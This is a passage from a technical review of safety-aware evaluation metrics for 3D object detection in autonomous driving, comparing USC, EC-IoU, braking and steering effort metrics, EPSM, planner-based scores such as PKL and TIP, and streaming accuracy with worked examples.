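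In the van example, the box that is 1 m too close scores 1. If the camera is level with the middle of the van, the box that is 1 m too far away covers about 91% of the outline and has a distance ratio of 0.95, for a score of 0.86. If the van's rear were only 5 m ahead, the same error would score 0.58. USC therefore penalizes this kind of error more at close range without a separate distance weight.

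The 2022 paper acknowledges that a detector could score perfectly by placing every box directly in front of the car, although the car would then never move. USC also scores only detected objects. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with the nuScenes Detection Score to produce NDS-USC, which also penalises false positives and misses. USC scores each frame separately, so a box can satisfy the requirement in two successive frames and still jump between them, giving the tracker a false velocity.

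To check whether USC relates to driving, the team compared several metrics with collision rates in a closed-loop simulation. The table gives the absolute Pearson correlations, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship:

| Metric | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

USC alone was barely better than NDS, while the average of the two was much better than either. This makes sense if NDS accounts for missed objects and USC for badly placed boxes. But a correlation across detectors can be imprecise. With ten detectors, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.925 would run from about 0.71 to 0.98, which includes the value for NDS. Collision rates also don't measure unnecessary braking, the main problem caused by boxes that are too close.

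Because USC stops at 1 once a box meets the requirement, it can't rank boxes that all pass. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed a more gradual measure, ego-centric IoU. It changes ordinary IoU by giving each point of the real object the weight

(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 2, the near end of a 4.5 m car centred 10 m ahead counts 2.5 times as much as the far end. At 50 m the ratio is only 1.2. If the predicted box for the nearer car is off by 1 m in either direction, ordinary IoU is 0.64. If we treat the boxes as strips along the road, EC-IoU is about 0.70 when the predicted box is too close and 0.57 when it is too far away.

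This distinction exposed a problem in a test of detectors that combine a car's sensors with roadside ones. Adding roadside lidar to a lidar-based detector raised its mAP, measured from the car's viewpoint, from 57.0% to 67.5%. When the 2026 study used EC-IoU to match boxes instead, mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The roadside data helped the detector find objects, but the detector tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

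Liao and colleagues also used EC-IoU to train SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that detects objects and plans a path. On nuScenes recordings, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. But NDS also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so anyone choosing between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one with more collisions. The test was open-loop, so it does not show how either version would drive.

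### From an error to a braking demand

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) expresses each error as the amount of braking or steering it would require. USC and EC-IoU do not account for speed, and the Object Criticality Model's weights have no physical unit.

Suppose that the ego vehicle is driving at speed v towards a stationary object at range R. During the reaction time t it travels v·t, leaving R − v·t for braking. With constant deceleration a, it needs v²/(2a) to stop. Setting these two distances equal gives

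a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.5 m before braking begins:

| Range | Distance left for braking | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.5 m | 20.5 m/s² (more than a car can manage) |
| 30 m | 25.5 m | 4.4 m/s² |
| 100 m | 95.5 m | 1.2 m/s² |

If the object is moving in the same direction, the closing speed replaces v. A car 30 m ahead travelling at 10 m/s requires braking at only 0.44 m/s², a tenth of what a stationary car would require.

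For missed objects, Kaul and colleagues define the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) as the highest deceleration required in any frame during the miss, capped at 10 m/s². They use the object's annotated speed and estimate its acceleration, so a braking car can require the ego vehicle to decelerate even while their speeds match. In one Argoverse 2 recording, a detector missed a vehicle in the ego lane for about 16 seconds. The MDR was 2.4 m/s², reached while the ego vehicle was closing in. The required deceleration fell to zero as both vehicles stopped.

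Phantom objects cause a different problem, because the car may brake for nothing. False Speed Reduction (FSR) multiplies the phantom's duration by the average braking it requires. The paper's main example is a phantom in nuScenes that lasted for 39 frames, or about 19 seconds, about 20 to 25 m ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s. It never required braking of more than 1.6 m/s², which is mild, but its FSR reached 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). A frame-by-frame score would have counted it as 39 separate false positives rather than one event.

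FSR doesn't predict how much speed a car would lose. The highest value in the study was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. Values can get this high because the recorded car never responds to the phantom, so the required braking keeps adding up, whereas a real car would slow down and need less braking. FSR can also score a long, gentle braking event higher than a short, hard one. In one scene, a phantom that required braking at 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s, even though the shorter event could be worse for a driver following close behind.

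The third metric, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), measures the sideways acceleration needed to avoid a collision by steering. The sideways distance between the two vehicles' centres must be at least half of each vehicle's width plus a safety margin. With the paper's values of 1.8 m for each vehicle's width and 0.5 m for the margin, that is 2.3 m. If the ego vehicle must move sideways by a distance y in time T, the required acceleration is 2y/T². If the object is straight ahead, the ego vehicle must move the full 2.3 m, and doing so in 1.7 seconds requires 1.6 m/s².

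Comparing MDR and LEA shows whether steering would be easier than braking. In one case, a detector missed a lead vehicle for 38 frames, and MDR reached its limit of 10 m/s² while LEA was only about 0.5 m/s². But LEA does not measure whether there is an empty adjacent lane to steer into.

### Which errors count as possible collisions?

The braking formula uses only the distance and speed along the ego vehicle's heading, so it would indicate braking even for a car parked far off to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore score an error only if the ego vehicle and the object could collide within the next five seconds.

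They test this with reachable sets, regions that contain the positions a vehicle could reach. Each set starts as an ellipse around the vehicle, moves at the vehicle's current velocity, and grows to allow for braking, accelerating and swerving. The error passes the test if the two ellipses overlap at any of the moments checked, which are 0.1 seconds apart.

With the paper's limit of 2 m/s² for sideways acceleration, each ellipse extends 0.9 m to either side at the start, 9.9 m after three seconds and 25.9 m after five. At five seconds, the ellipses of two vehicles side by side could overlap even if the vehicles were more than 50 m apart. The test doesn't use lanes, kerbs or barriers, so an oncoming car on the other side of a divided road can count as a possible collision.

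As a result, 98% of missed objects and 93% of phantoms in nuScenes passed. Among the missed cars that the study rated critical, about 90% were outside the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 m.

Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle and checks whether their boxes overlap. Only 2% of missed objects and 1% of phantoms counted as critical under this test, and the number of critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47. This test has the opposite weakness because it can exclude a vehicle that would hit the car only after changing course.

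### What the effort metrics found

The study compared three systems on the validation data of nuScenes and Argoverse 2: AB3DMOT (a tracker run on another model's detections), CenterPoint and BEVFusion. The first two use lidar, and BEVFusion uses lidar and cameras. An object counted as missed if no box lay within 2 m of its centre, and a box with no matching object counted as a phantom. The team then grouped errors in successive frames into tracks, so each missed car or phantom got one score. It rated a missed object critical at an MDR of 4 m/s² or more, and a phantom critical at an FSR of 2.5 m/s or more.

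Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds. Even allowing for the overly broad collision test, most errors in these datasets would have demanded little from the car. The results for cars, with effort added up over all error tracks, were as follows:

| Dataset | System | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
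| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 9,074 | 21,214 | 56,614 | 5,315 |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 8,162 | 16,419 | 108,054 | 12,025 |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 8,617 | 19,261 | 7,490 | 1,780 |

FSR can show differences that a count of phantom cars misses. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, but its phantoms required about 50% more braking in total because they lasted longer.

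The case for total MDR is weaker, because the three systems have similar average severity, at 2.0 to 2.5 m/s² per missed car, and the total therefore mostly reflects the number of misses. Kaul and colleagues argue that the total separates systems whose average severity is similar, but a simple count puts the three systems in the same order on both datasets, and the same is true for trucks. MDR is more useful for finding individual misses worth investigating.

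The comparison between systems also depends on the confidence threshold, which was 0.1 for all three. Their confidence scores are not calibrated in the same way, so at this threshold one system may report many doubtful objects and another very few. This may partly explain why BEVFusion reported few phantoms but missed many objects on nuScenes. Kaul and colleagues list the shared threshold as a limitation and suggest comparing systems at equal recall.

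It is also unclear how much the new metrics add to older ones. FSR ranked phantoms in nearly the same order as TTC, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (negative because a shorter time means more danger). MDR correlated much more weakly with TTC, at −0.30. Of the missed objects with an MDR above 3 m/s², 32% had a TTC of more than 4 seconds, so a normal TTC threshold would have excluded them. Some of these may be dangers that TTC doesn't capture, but many could be vehicles outside the ego lane that the collision test should have removed.

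### Combining objects with lanes

Whether a missed car is dangerous often depends on which lane it is in, and the ego vehicle may also have detected the lanes incorrectly. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a combined score for object and lane detection. It builds on the same group's earlier object metric from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020). In one of that paper's examples, a detector reports no phantom objects and finds five of nine real ones, but misses a cyclist on a possible collision course. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 56%, and its safety score is 0.

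EPSM weights each object by its criticality multiplied by the likely severity of a collision. Criticality depends mainly on TTC and the predicted closest pass. For pedestrians, criticality is 1 anywhere within the distance they could walk in four seconds. Severity comes from statistical models of injuries in real crashes. The worst error counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the next worst counts four times as much, so that many correct detections cannot hide one serious miss.

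A separate score measures how far ahead and how accurately the system detects its lane. The formula that combines the object and lane scores gives more weight to the lower one. For example, an object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give 0.39, while their simple average is 0.6. EPSM then subtracts points if a missed object is inside a wrongly detected lane. It adds a small bonus if the system detected its own lane well and the missed object is in the next lane. Taken literally, a system can score higher by missing a harmless car than by detecting it.

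The team tested EPSM on 159 DeepAccident scenarios that end in a crash. In one, the system fails to detect a car approaching a junction from the left. The object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the car gets closer, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all scenarios, the F1 score for objects averaged 0.97 and the EPSM score averaged 0.55.

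This shows that EPSM responds to the errors it was designed for, but it is not evidence that EPSM predicts crashes, because the team simulated the detection errors instead of running real detectors and did not compare the scores with how a car would have driven. Gamerdinger and colleagues report that safety scores and ordinary performance scores agree in most scenarios.

### How far can these weights be trusted?

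All of these metrics depend on choices that the data cannot determine, such as the cutoff distance, the assumed motion and the severity thresholds. The 2 m matching rule also affects the scores, because a box that is 2.1 m off counts as both a missed car and a phantom, and the miss may get a high MDR even though a planner could have handled the error. Kaul and colleagues present their metrics as a way to find failures worth examining, and state that the metrics do not replace closed-loop validation. They propose adding map data to the collision test and checking the flagged errors by hand or in closed loop.

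The metrics would have given mixed results on the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. The pedestrian in San Francisco was 6.6 m ahead of the Cruise robotaxi when she entered its lane, and the car was travelling at about 8.5 m/s. The braking formula gives a required deceleration of roughly 9 m/s², close to the maximum, so MDR would have rated any frame in which the software had lost her as extremely serious.

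In Tempe, Uber's software never lost track of the pedestrian, so MDR would have no missed object to score if the matching rule ignored labels, as USC does. The Object Criticality Model could have registered part of the problem only if the software had misjudged her current velocity as well as her future path.

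## Can a planner be used to grade perception?

A tester can weight perception errors by their effect on a planner rather than by a formula chosen in advance. The tester runs the planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and measures how much its output changes. A missed car that would not have affected the plan then has almost no effect on the score. The drawback is that the score depends on the planner as well as the detector.

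### How PKL works

Most work of this kind builds on planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues proposed in 2020. It has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to plan. Its input is a bird's-eye grid that extends from 17 m behind the car to 60 m ahead and 38.5 m to each side, in cells of 0.3 m. The grid shows crossings, walkways, car parks, and the outlines of all objects at five moments in the past two seconds. For a series of moments over the next four seconds, the network gives the probability that the car will be in each cell. It learns this from 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories in nuScenes, using ground-truth objects.
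2. Run the trained planner on the ground-truth objects in a test scene.
3. Run it again on the same scene with the detector's objects instead.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities at each future moment, and add up the differences.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the probability of a cell given the true objects and q is its probability given the detected ones, the divergence is

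D = sum over all cells of p × ln(p / q)

This is zero if the two distributions are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of 0 and higher scores are worse.

Suppose that the planner has only two possible outputs, "go" and "stop", and that the road is clear:

| Planner's input | Go | Stop | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Phantom object ahead | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
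| Phantom object beside the road | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

For the phantom ahead, the calculation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8). A detection benchmark would count one false positive in each case, but the phantom ahead has more than 500 times the effect on PKL.

The real planner behaves similarly. In the deletion test where NDS was insensitive to which vehicles were missing, Philion and colleagues found that PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They also placed a small phantom at each point of a grid around the car and found that the most harmful positions were mostly on the car's likely path. When they removed real objects one at a time, the ones that mattered most were not always the closest.

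### What PKL assumes

The derivation of PKL begins with a broader question: how would the future positions of all road users change if the ego vehicle's perception were faulty? Answering this in full would require a model of how everyone reacts to everyone else. Philion and colleagues avoid this with three assumptions:

- All road users choose their future movements from what they observe at the start, so nobody reacts to anything that happens later.
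- They therefore move independently of each other.
- The ego vehicle's position at one future moment is independent of its position at the next.

The probability of a whole future is then a product of separate terms, one for each road user at each moment. Faulty perception in the ego vehicle changes only the ego vehicle's terms. The other terms are the same in p and q, so they cancel in the ratio p/q, leaving a formula that requires only the ego vehicle's planner.

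The first assumption matters most. PKL measures how an error changes the plan at one moment, but not what happens once the car follows that plan. If a phantom object makes the car brake, the score doesn't include how the driver behind responds. The third assumption means the planner's output doesn't show which positions belong to the same path.

PKL also doesn't measure errors in information that the planner doesn't use. The planner's input has eight layers, three for the map and five for object outlines, so it contains no object labels. If Uber's software in Tempe had drawn accurate boxes around the pedestrian while switching her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", PKL with this planner would have been zero.

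The planner is only moderately accurate. On average, the position it predicted as most likely was 1.27 m from where the car actually went. Philion and colleagues claim only that it is good enough to distinguish important objects from unimportant ones.

### Does PKL match human judgement?

To check this, the team surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared two-second animations of the same scene with different detection errors and chose the set of errors they considered more dangerous. They agreed with PKL over NDS in 79% of 730 responses across 75 scenes.

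That figure applies only to scenes where the two metrics disagree, because the team selected only those scenes. The simulated errors may also have favoured PKL, because every frame contained exactly one phantom and a phantom's position does not affect NDS. NDS is also designed for a whole dataset, so the team had to approximate it for each short clip.

Some workers misunderstood the task. The survey called the car Herbie to encourage empathy, and one worker commented that "Herbie runs into an object", apparently mistaking a detection error for a real crash. Even workers who understood the task judged how dangerous an error looked, which is weaker evidence than a driving test.

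### Rescoring the nuScenes leaderboard

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) computed PKL for all submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all submissions, but only 0.47 among the competitive detectors, those with an mAP above 0.45. Either metric can separate good detectors from poor ones, but the two often rank the best detectors differently.

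The comparison also revealed that PKL depends heavily on how hard a scene is to plan for. The table gives median PKL (lower is better) and mAP (higher is better) for two lidar-based detectors, Noah and MEGVII, and the camera-based MonoDIS:

| Detector | PKL, all scenes | PKL, rain | PKL, night | mAP, all scenes | mAP, rain | mAP, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
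| MEGVII | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| MonoDIS | 1.79 | 2.52 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

At night, MonoDIS lost almost three quarters of its mAP, yet its PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. Someone who compared only PKL by day and by night would wrongly conclude that MonoDIS detects objects better at night.

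Speed has a similar effect. Noah's median PKL was 0.14 when the car was stationary, 1.15 when it was moving at up to 2 m/s, and 0.26 at 10 to 12 m/s. The score is probably lower at 10 to 12 m/s because the car's path is easier to predict, not because errors are safer, since higher speeds leave less time to react. PKL is therefore more useful for comparing detectors on the same scenes than for comparing conditions.

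At intersections, PKL behaved more like a safety metric should. It got worse for all three detectors while mAP barely changed, as expected if the objects are no harder to detect but errors affect the plan more. PKL may be worse there partly because the planner does not receive the car's route as input, so it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right. Guo and colleagues proposed adding the route.

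PKL also doesn't use confidence scores, so the tester has to choose a confidence threshold. The study used the one that gave each detector the highest F1 score for each class. With the threshold for cars at 0.3, Noah scored better than MEGVII (0.71 against 0.77), but at 0.2 it scored worse (0.93 against 0.85).

The choice of average matters as well. Guo and colleagues mostly used the median to reduce the influence of outliers, but a detector could fail badly in one frame in 100 without noticeably changing the median. *Object criticality for safer navigation* uses both the mean and the median, which makes such failures easier to notice.

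A planner can also behave oddly in situations unlike its training data. With a ring of phantom cars 3 m from the ego vehicle, PKL fell from 217 with 10 cars to 179 with 30, although 30 phantoms are surely no better than 10. For comparison, a detector that reported nothing had a mean PKL of about 55.

### Comparing PKL with a formula

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model, which weights objects by distance and predicted course. The two metrics had a rank correlation of only 0.32 on 894 nuScenes frames. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they deleted detected cars near the ego vehicle in scenes with at most four cars. PKL reacted more strongly to false detections, while the Object Criticality Model reacted more strongly to missed cars.

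In one frame, the ego vehicle is turning right at an intersection while two other cars cross in front of it. A version of PointPillars detected both cars but also reported two phantoms almost directly ahead. A second detector, SSN, reported no such phantoms. The criticality-weighted F1 score was higher for SSN (0.96) than for PointPillars (0.69). PKL, where lower is better, favoured PointPillars despite the phantoms, with 0.68 against 3.67 for SSN.

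The team then added another phantom to this frame, which raised the PKL of PointPillars from 0.68 to 20.74, although a similar error had had little effect before. Removing SSN's detection of the closest car slightly improved SSN's PKL, from 3.67 to 3.31. The missed car apparently offset another error, bringing the plan closer to the one based on the true objects. Judging perception by the resulting plan generally has this weakness, because two errors that cancel out in one frame may not do so in the next.

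Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using the two metrics together. They did not test either against driving outcomes, so the disagreements don't show which is the better guide to safety.

### When the path stays the same

Suppose a detector reports phantom cars on both sides of the ego vehicle. The planner may still keep the vehicle going straight, in which case PKL would hardly change, even though the planner now rates that path as a narrow gap between two obstacles.

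Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that a metric should examine how the planner evaluates its options as well as which one it chooses. In a road test at QCraft, the self-driving company where they worked, a slow-moving car was braking gently behind another vehicle when its detector reported an object close in front that wasn't there. The planned path changed little because the car was already slow and braking, and the size of the PKL score was only 0.8. But the planned jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, went from −0.72 to −76.4 m/s³, far beyond the usual limit of around −1 m/s³.

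A perception error can also change the car's path considerably without making the drive worse. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a small error may switch it from one side to the other.

Their alternative, called TIP after the paper's title, applies to planners that assign a utility to each possible action. The expected utility of an action is its utility in each possible state of the world, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up. TIP is then computed as follows:

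1. Find the best action given the true objects.
2. Collect the other actions that the planner considers, with either the true or the detected objects.
3. For each of these, calculate the best action's lead, meaning its expected utility minus that of the alternative. Do this once with the true objects and once with the detected ones.
4. Subtract the first lead from the second. The lowest result across all alternatives is the TIP score.

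A score of zero means the error did not weaken the case for the best action against any alternative. More negative scores are worse.

In one of the paper's examples, a car 2 m wide is on a road 6 m wide, with a traffic cone somewhere on a line across the road. The cone is between 2 and 3 m left of centre, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 m left of centre. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car would hit the cone and 0 otherwise. Braking hard always has a utility of −5.

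| Cone position | Drive on | Brake hard | Lead of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Detected | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The lead falls from 5 to −5, so TIP is −10. If the detector had placed the cone between 1 and 2 m to the left instead, the position would still have been wrong, but the car would have missed the cone either way and TIP would have been zero.

Li and Yang call an error planning-invariant if it leaves the comparison between two actions unchanged, and planning-critical if it changes that comparison. Most real errors are a mixture. To separate the two parts, they treat the error as a vector whose entries are the detected probability of each cone position minus the true probability. A second vector contains the difference in utility between the two actions at each position. The part of the error along this second vector is planning-critical, and the part at right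 angles to it is planning-invariant. In the cone example, the critical part makes up a third of the error's squared length. This share is less useful than the change in the lead, because it would halve if the road were twice as wide, even though the decision would be the same.

A planning-critical error can also strengthen the planner's preference for the right action. PKL penalizes this, but TIP does not. In the go-or-stop example, suppose that a detection error reduces the probability of "stop" from 0.1 to 0.0001 on a clear road. The car is more likely to go, which is correct, but the divergence is 0.60, about half that of the phantom ahead. The ratio p/q becomes very large when q is close to zero, so changes to unlikely options can dominate PKL. Li and Yang found cases like this when they applied TIP to the planner from the PKL paper. In some, the best action was to stay still with or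 without the errors, yet PKL was large.

In a repeat of the human study that used errors from real detectors, ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenarios in which the metrics disagreed. The drivers agreed with TIP over NDS 82% of the time, but with TIP over PKL only 61% of the time. This study has the same selection problem as the earlier one.

NDS, PKL and TIP ranked three detectors in the same order. But as one detector was trained, NDS tended to keep rising through all 15 passes over the data, while PKL and TIP improved little after the seventh. A developer who chose the final version by its NDS could have ended up with a worse detector for that planner.

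### Weights from a cost function

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, tried to keep the planning information without depending on a particular planner. They used a cost function, which penalises actions for things like coming close to another vehicle. Different planners can minimise the same cost function in different ways. For driving, Ivanovic and Pavone learned the function's coefficients from recordings of human drivers.

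The next step is to calculate the gradient of the cost, which is how quickly the cost would change if each road user's position changed slightly. A road user with a large gradient has a large influence on the plan, so errors about that road user count for more in an otherwise ordinary accuracy metric.

In one simulated example, another vehicle is approaching head-on. Two forecasts of its path are equally inaccurate, but one veers towards the ego vehicle and the other away from it. The gradients are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true path. The weight is 1 plus any excess over the true path's gradient, so the two errors get weights of 1.33 and 1. (The paper describes the first score as 25% higher, but these weights make it 33% higher.)

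Li and Yang object that a gradient describes only small changes, while perception errors can be large. Suppose that the cost of being near an object is 1 divided by the distance in metres:

| True distance | Detected distance | Error weighted by gradient | Actual change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The gradient method rates the second error as worse, although the first changes the cost more. The method also still depends partly on the planner, because someone has to choose the terms in the cost function. A planner that penalises close passes heavily will produce different weights from one that mainly penalises delay.

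### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

All of these methods need a detector's output, but a planner can also be used to find out in advance where a missed object would matter. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a hypothetical object at one location after another and checks whether the planner's action changes. The locations where it changes form what the paper calls the decision-sensitivity field.

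Their main planner is a simple controller that keeps its speed, slows down if an object requires deceleration of at least 1 m/s², or brakes hard if one requires at least 3.5 m/s². For example, ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 10 m/s must decelerate at 1 m/s² to stop within 50 m, and at 3.5 m/s² to stop within about 14 m. For stationary objects in the car's lane, the field therefore covers the first 50 m ahead while the controller is keeping its speed. Once the controller is slowing down for something else, the field shrinks to the first 14 m, because only an object there would change its action. When it is already braking hard, the field is empty because there is no stronger action.

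An empty field doesn't mean that the action is right, since the car may be braking for an object that isn't there. Pham Cong and colleagues therefore also identify the current action's "support", meaning the detections that justify it.

The field and the support can save computing time. A detector first processes a low-resolution image, then re-examines at high resolution only the regions they identify. On three driving datasets, this method processed about a quarter of the pixels and led to the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. It also found 41% to 75% of the objects that the low-resolution pass had missed and that were each enough to require braking.

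A tester could use the same field to decide which missed objects to count. The phantom grid in the PKL study was an early version of this idea, though it measured how far the plan shifted rather than whether the action changed. The main probing experiments use a probe of fixed size and closing speed, so they can miss a location where only a faster object would matter. Because the method adds one object at a time, it can also miss cases where two objects matter only in combination. The team proves that this cannot happen for two types of planner, including the braking controller, but the proof does not cover planners in general.

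### Does a score carry over to another planner?

Ivanovic and Pavone list several problems with tying a metric to one planner. If the score gets worse, it may be unclear whether the detector or the planner caused the drop, since a better planner might have handled the same errors. A planner that expects a particular input format also favours detectors that produce it. They also argue that neural planners like the one PKL uses are much less common in real systems than other kinds.

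Experiments confirm that different planners need different things from perception. Li and Yang tested two versions of a car travelling at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that its detector had missed. One version limited its braking to 4 m/s² for comfort and needed about 30 m to stop, while the other could brake at 6 m/s² and needed about 20 m. For the car with the 4 m/s² limit, TIP rated a miss at 30 m as worse than one at 20 m, because at 20 m the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it, whereas PKL rated the miss at 20 m as worse.

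Li and Yang present this as a strength of TIP, because it identifies the missed detections that cause avoidable collisions. But detecting an obstacle 20 m away is still useful if braking makes the crash less severe. Uber's software in Tempe was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash, and a metric based on a planner with the same design would undervalue such detections.

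Pham Cong and colleagues provide a more direct test. They took the regions that mattered to their straight-path braking controller and used them for two other planners, one that brakes along a curved path and one that selects from 15 fixed trajectories. The table shows how often each planner's action matched the one from a full high-resolution image:

| Planner and dataset | Its own regions | Regions from the straight-path controller | Whole image at lower resolution |
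|---|---|---|---|
| Curved path, nuScenes | 98.5% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Curved path, Argoverse 2 | 97.5% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Curved path, Argoverse-HD | 97.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Fixed trajectories, NAVSIM | 97.8% | 96.5% | 94.1% |

The differences look small because most frames require no braking. On Argoverse 2, borrowed regions more than doubled the share of mismatched actions, from 2.5% to 5.4%. For the curved-path planner, they were no better than processing the whole image at a lower resolution. They did help the trajectory selector, so some of what matters to one planner also matters to another. The experiment tested where to look, not how to rank detectors, but it suggests that a ranking could also change with the planner.

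Defenders of these metrics accept that the scores depend on the planner. Li and Yang say this is "not necessarily a drawback" if testers validate the planner first and compare only scores from the same planner. Their own planner had driven 10,000 miles a week in road tests, with one human intervention every 111 miles. They estimate that the PKL planner's validation data covered less than 200 miles.

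Using a planner to grade perception is reasonable for a company choosing a detector for its own cars, because it wants to know which errors affect the planner it uses. It would need to repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changed. The approach works less well for a public leaderboard, whose users have many different planners. Philion and colleagues say they do not want PKL to be the only metric for detectors, and closed-loop results from CARLA also count against relying on planner-centric metrics alone.

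Validation matters because these metrics compare two runs of the same planner, so they cannot reveal a fault present in both. Waymo's school bus recall involved software that sometimes drove on because it treated the car as blocking the bus. A planner with this fault might drive on whether or not the detector had found the bus, and PKL would then not penalize the missed detection.

A tester can reduce this risk by using several planners. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) uses two published planners, PDM-Closed and IDM, at 1,440 moments from recorded drives. Each planner runs on reference tracks, on tracks from a low-compute detector and on tracks from a higher-compute one. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the planner, so nothing carries over from an earlier run. If an error is serious with both planners, the result is less likely to be a quirk of either one. But the test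 is open-loop, so it shows how the plans differ, not how well the car would drive.

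## How should slow perception be scored?

The tests in the previous section gave the planner each detector's boxes as if they had been computed instantly. On a real car, computing them takes time, and the scene changes in the meantime. Latency is the time between a sensor reading and the output computed from it. *SPARK* (2026), a paper on perception for autonomous racing, points out that benchmarks like nuScenes leave latency out of their metrics.

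### Right when measured, wrong on arrival

Suppose that a car 4.5 m long is closing on the ego vehicle at 15 m/s. A detector draws a perfect box around it but takes 100 ms to do so, and by then the car is 1.5 m closer. The box and the car now overlap along 3 m and together cover 6 m, so their IoU is 0.5. The box fails the 0.7 threshold that Waymo's benchmark uses for vehicles, although it passes a 2 m centre-distance test. Longer delays quickly make it worse:

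| Age of the box | Displacement | IoU | nuScenes distance tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.75 m | 0.71 | 1, 2 and 4 m |
| 100 ms | 1.5 m | 0.50 | 2 and 4 m |
| 200 ms | 3.0 m | 0.20 | 4 m |
| 300 ms | 4.5 m | 0 | None |

The ego vehicle can correct for the part of this displacement that comes from its own movement, which it measures. To correct for the rest, it has to estimate the other car's velocity.

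The error is much harder to see in a camera image. If the car is straight ahead and its front was 30 m away when the camera recorded it, it looks only about 5% wider and taller 100 ms later, so the old and new image boxes have an IoU of about 0.9. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 500 ms delay, where the boxes still overlap enough in the image but hardly at all on the ground.

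Delays of this size are realistic. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes 100 ms as a widely used upper limit on latency for city driving. *ADPerf* (2025) measured the open-source driving system Autoware in a simulator, where its detection pipeline took 128 ms on average and dropped 6.8% of the lidar frames. Latency rose with the number of objects detected, so the output is likely to be most out of date in crowded scenes.

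### Streaming accuracy

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a single score for accuracy and latency, which they called streaming accuracy. It works like this:

1. The model receives each frame of a recording at the time the camera recorded it. It can skip frames, and it can produce an output whenever it is ready.
2. At the time of each frame, the scoring program takes the latest output that the model has finished, whichever frame that output came from.
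3. The program compares this output with the ground truth for the current moment.
4. It computes the usual score over all these pairs. If the usual score is average precision, the result is streaming AP.

Each output stays in use until the next one is finished. If a detector takes 100 ms per frame and always starts on a new frame as soon as it can, its latest output is roughly 100 to 200 ms old. In the example above, the box would be 1.5 m off when it arrived and 3 m off just before the next box replaced it, so it would end up failing the 2 m test as well.

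The model can predict where objects are now instead of reporting where they were in the last frame it processed. A tester can also account for the planner's computing time by comparing each output with the scene at the moment the planner would finish.

### How much did scores fall?

Li and colleagues tested this on Argoverse-HD, a set of driving videos in which they had annotated two-dimensional boxes 30 times a second. The validation data contained 24 videos with about 15,000 frames in total. The results on a single graphics processor (GPU), a GTX 1080 Ti, were as follows:

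| Method | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector (HTC), scored offline | Not counted | 38.0 |
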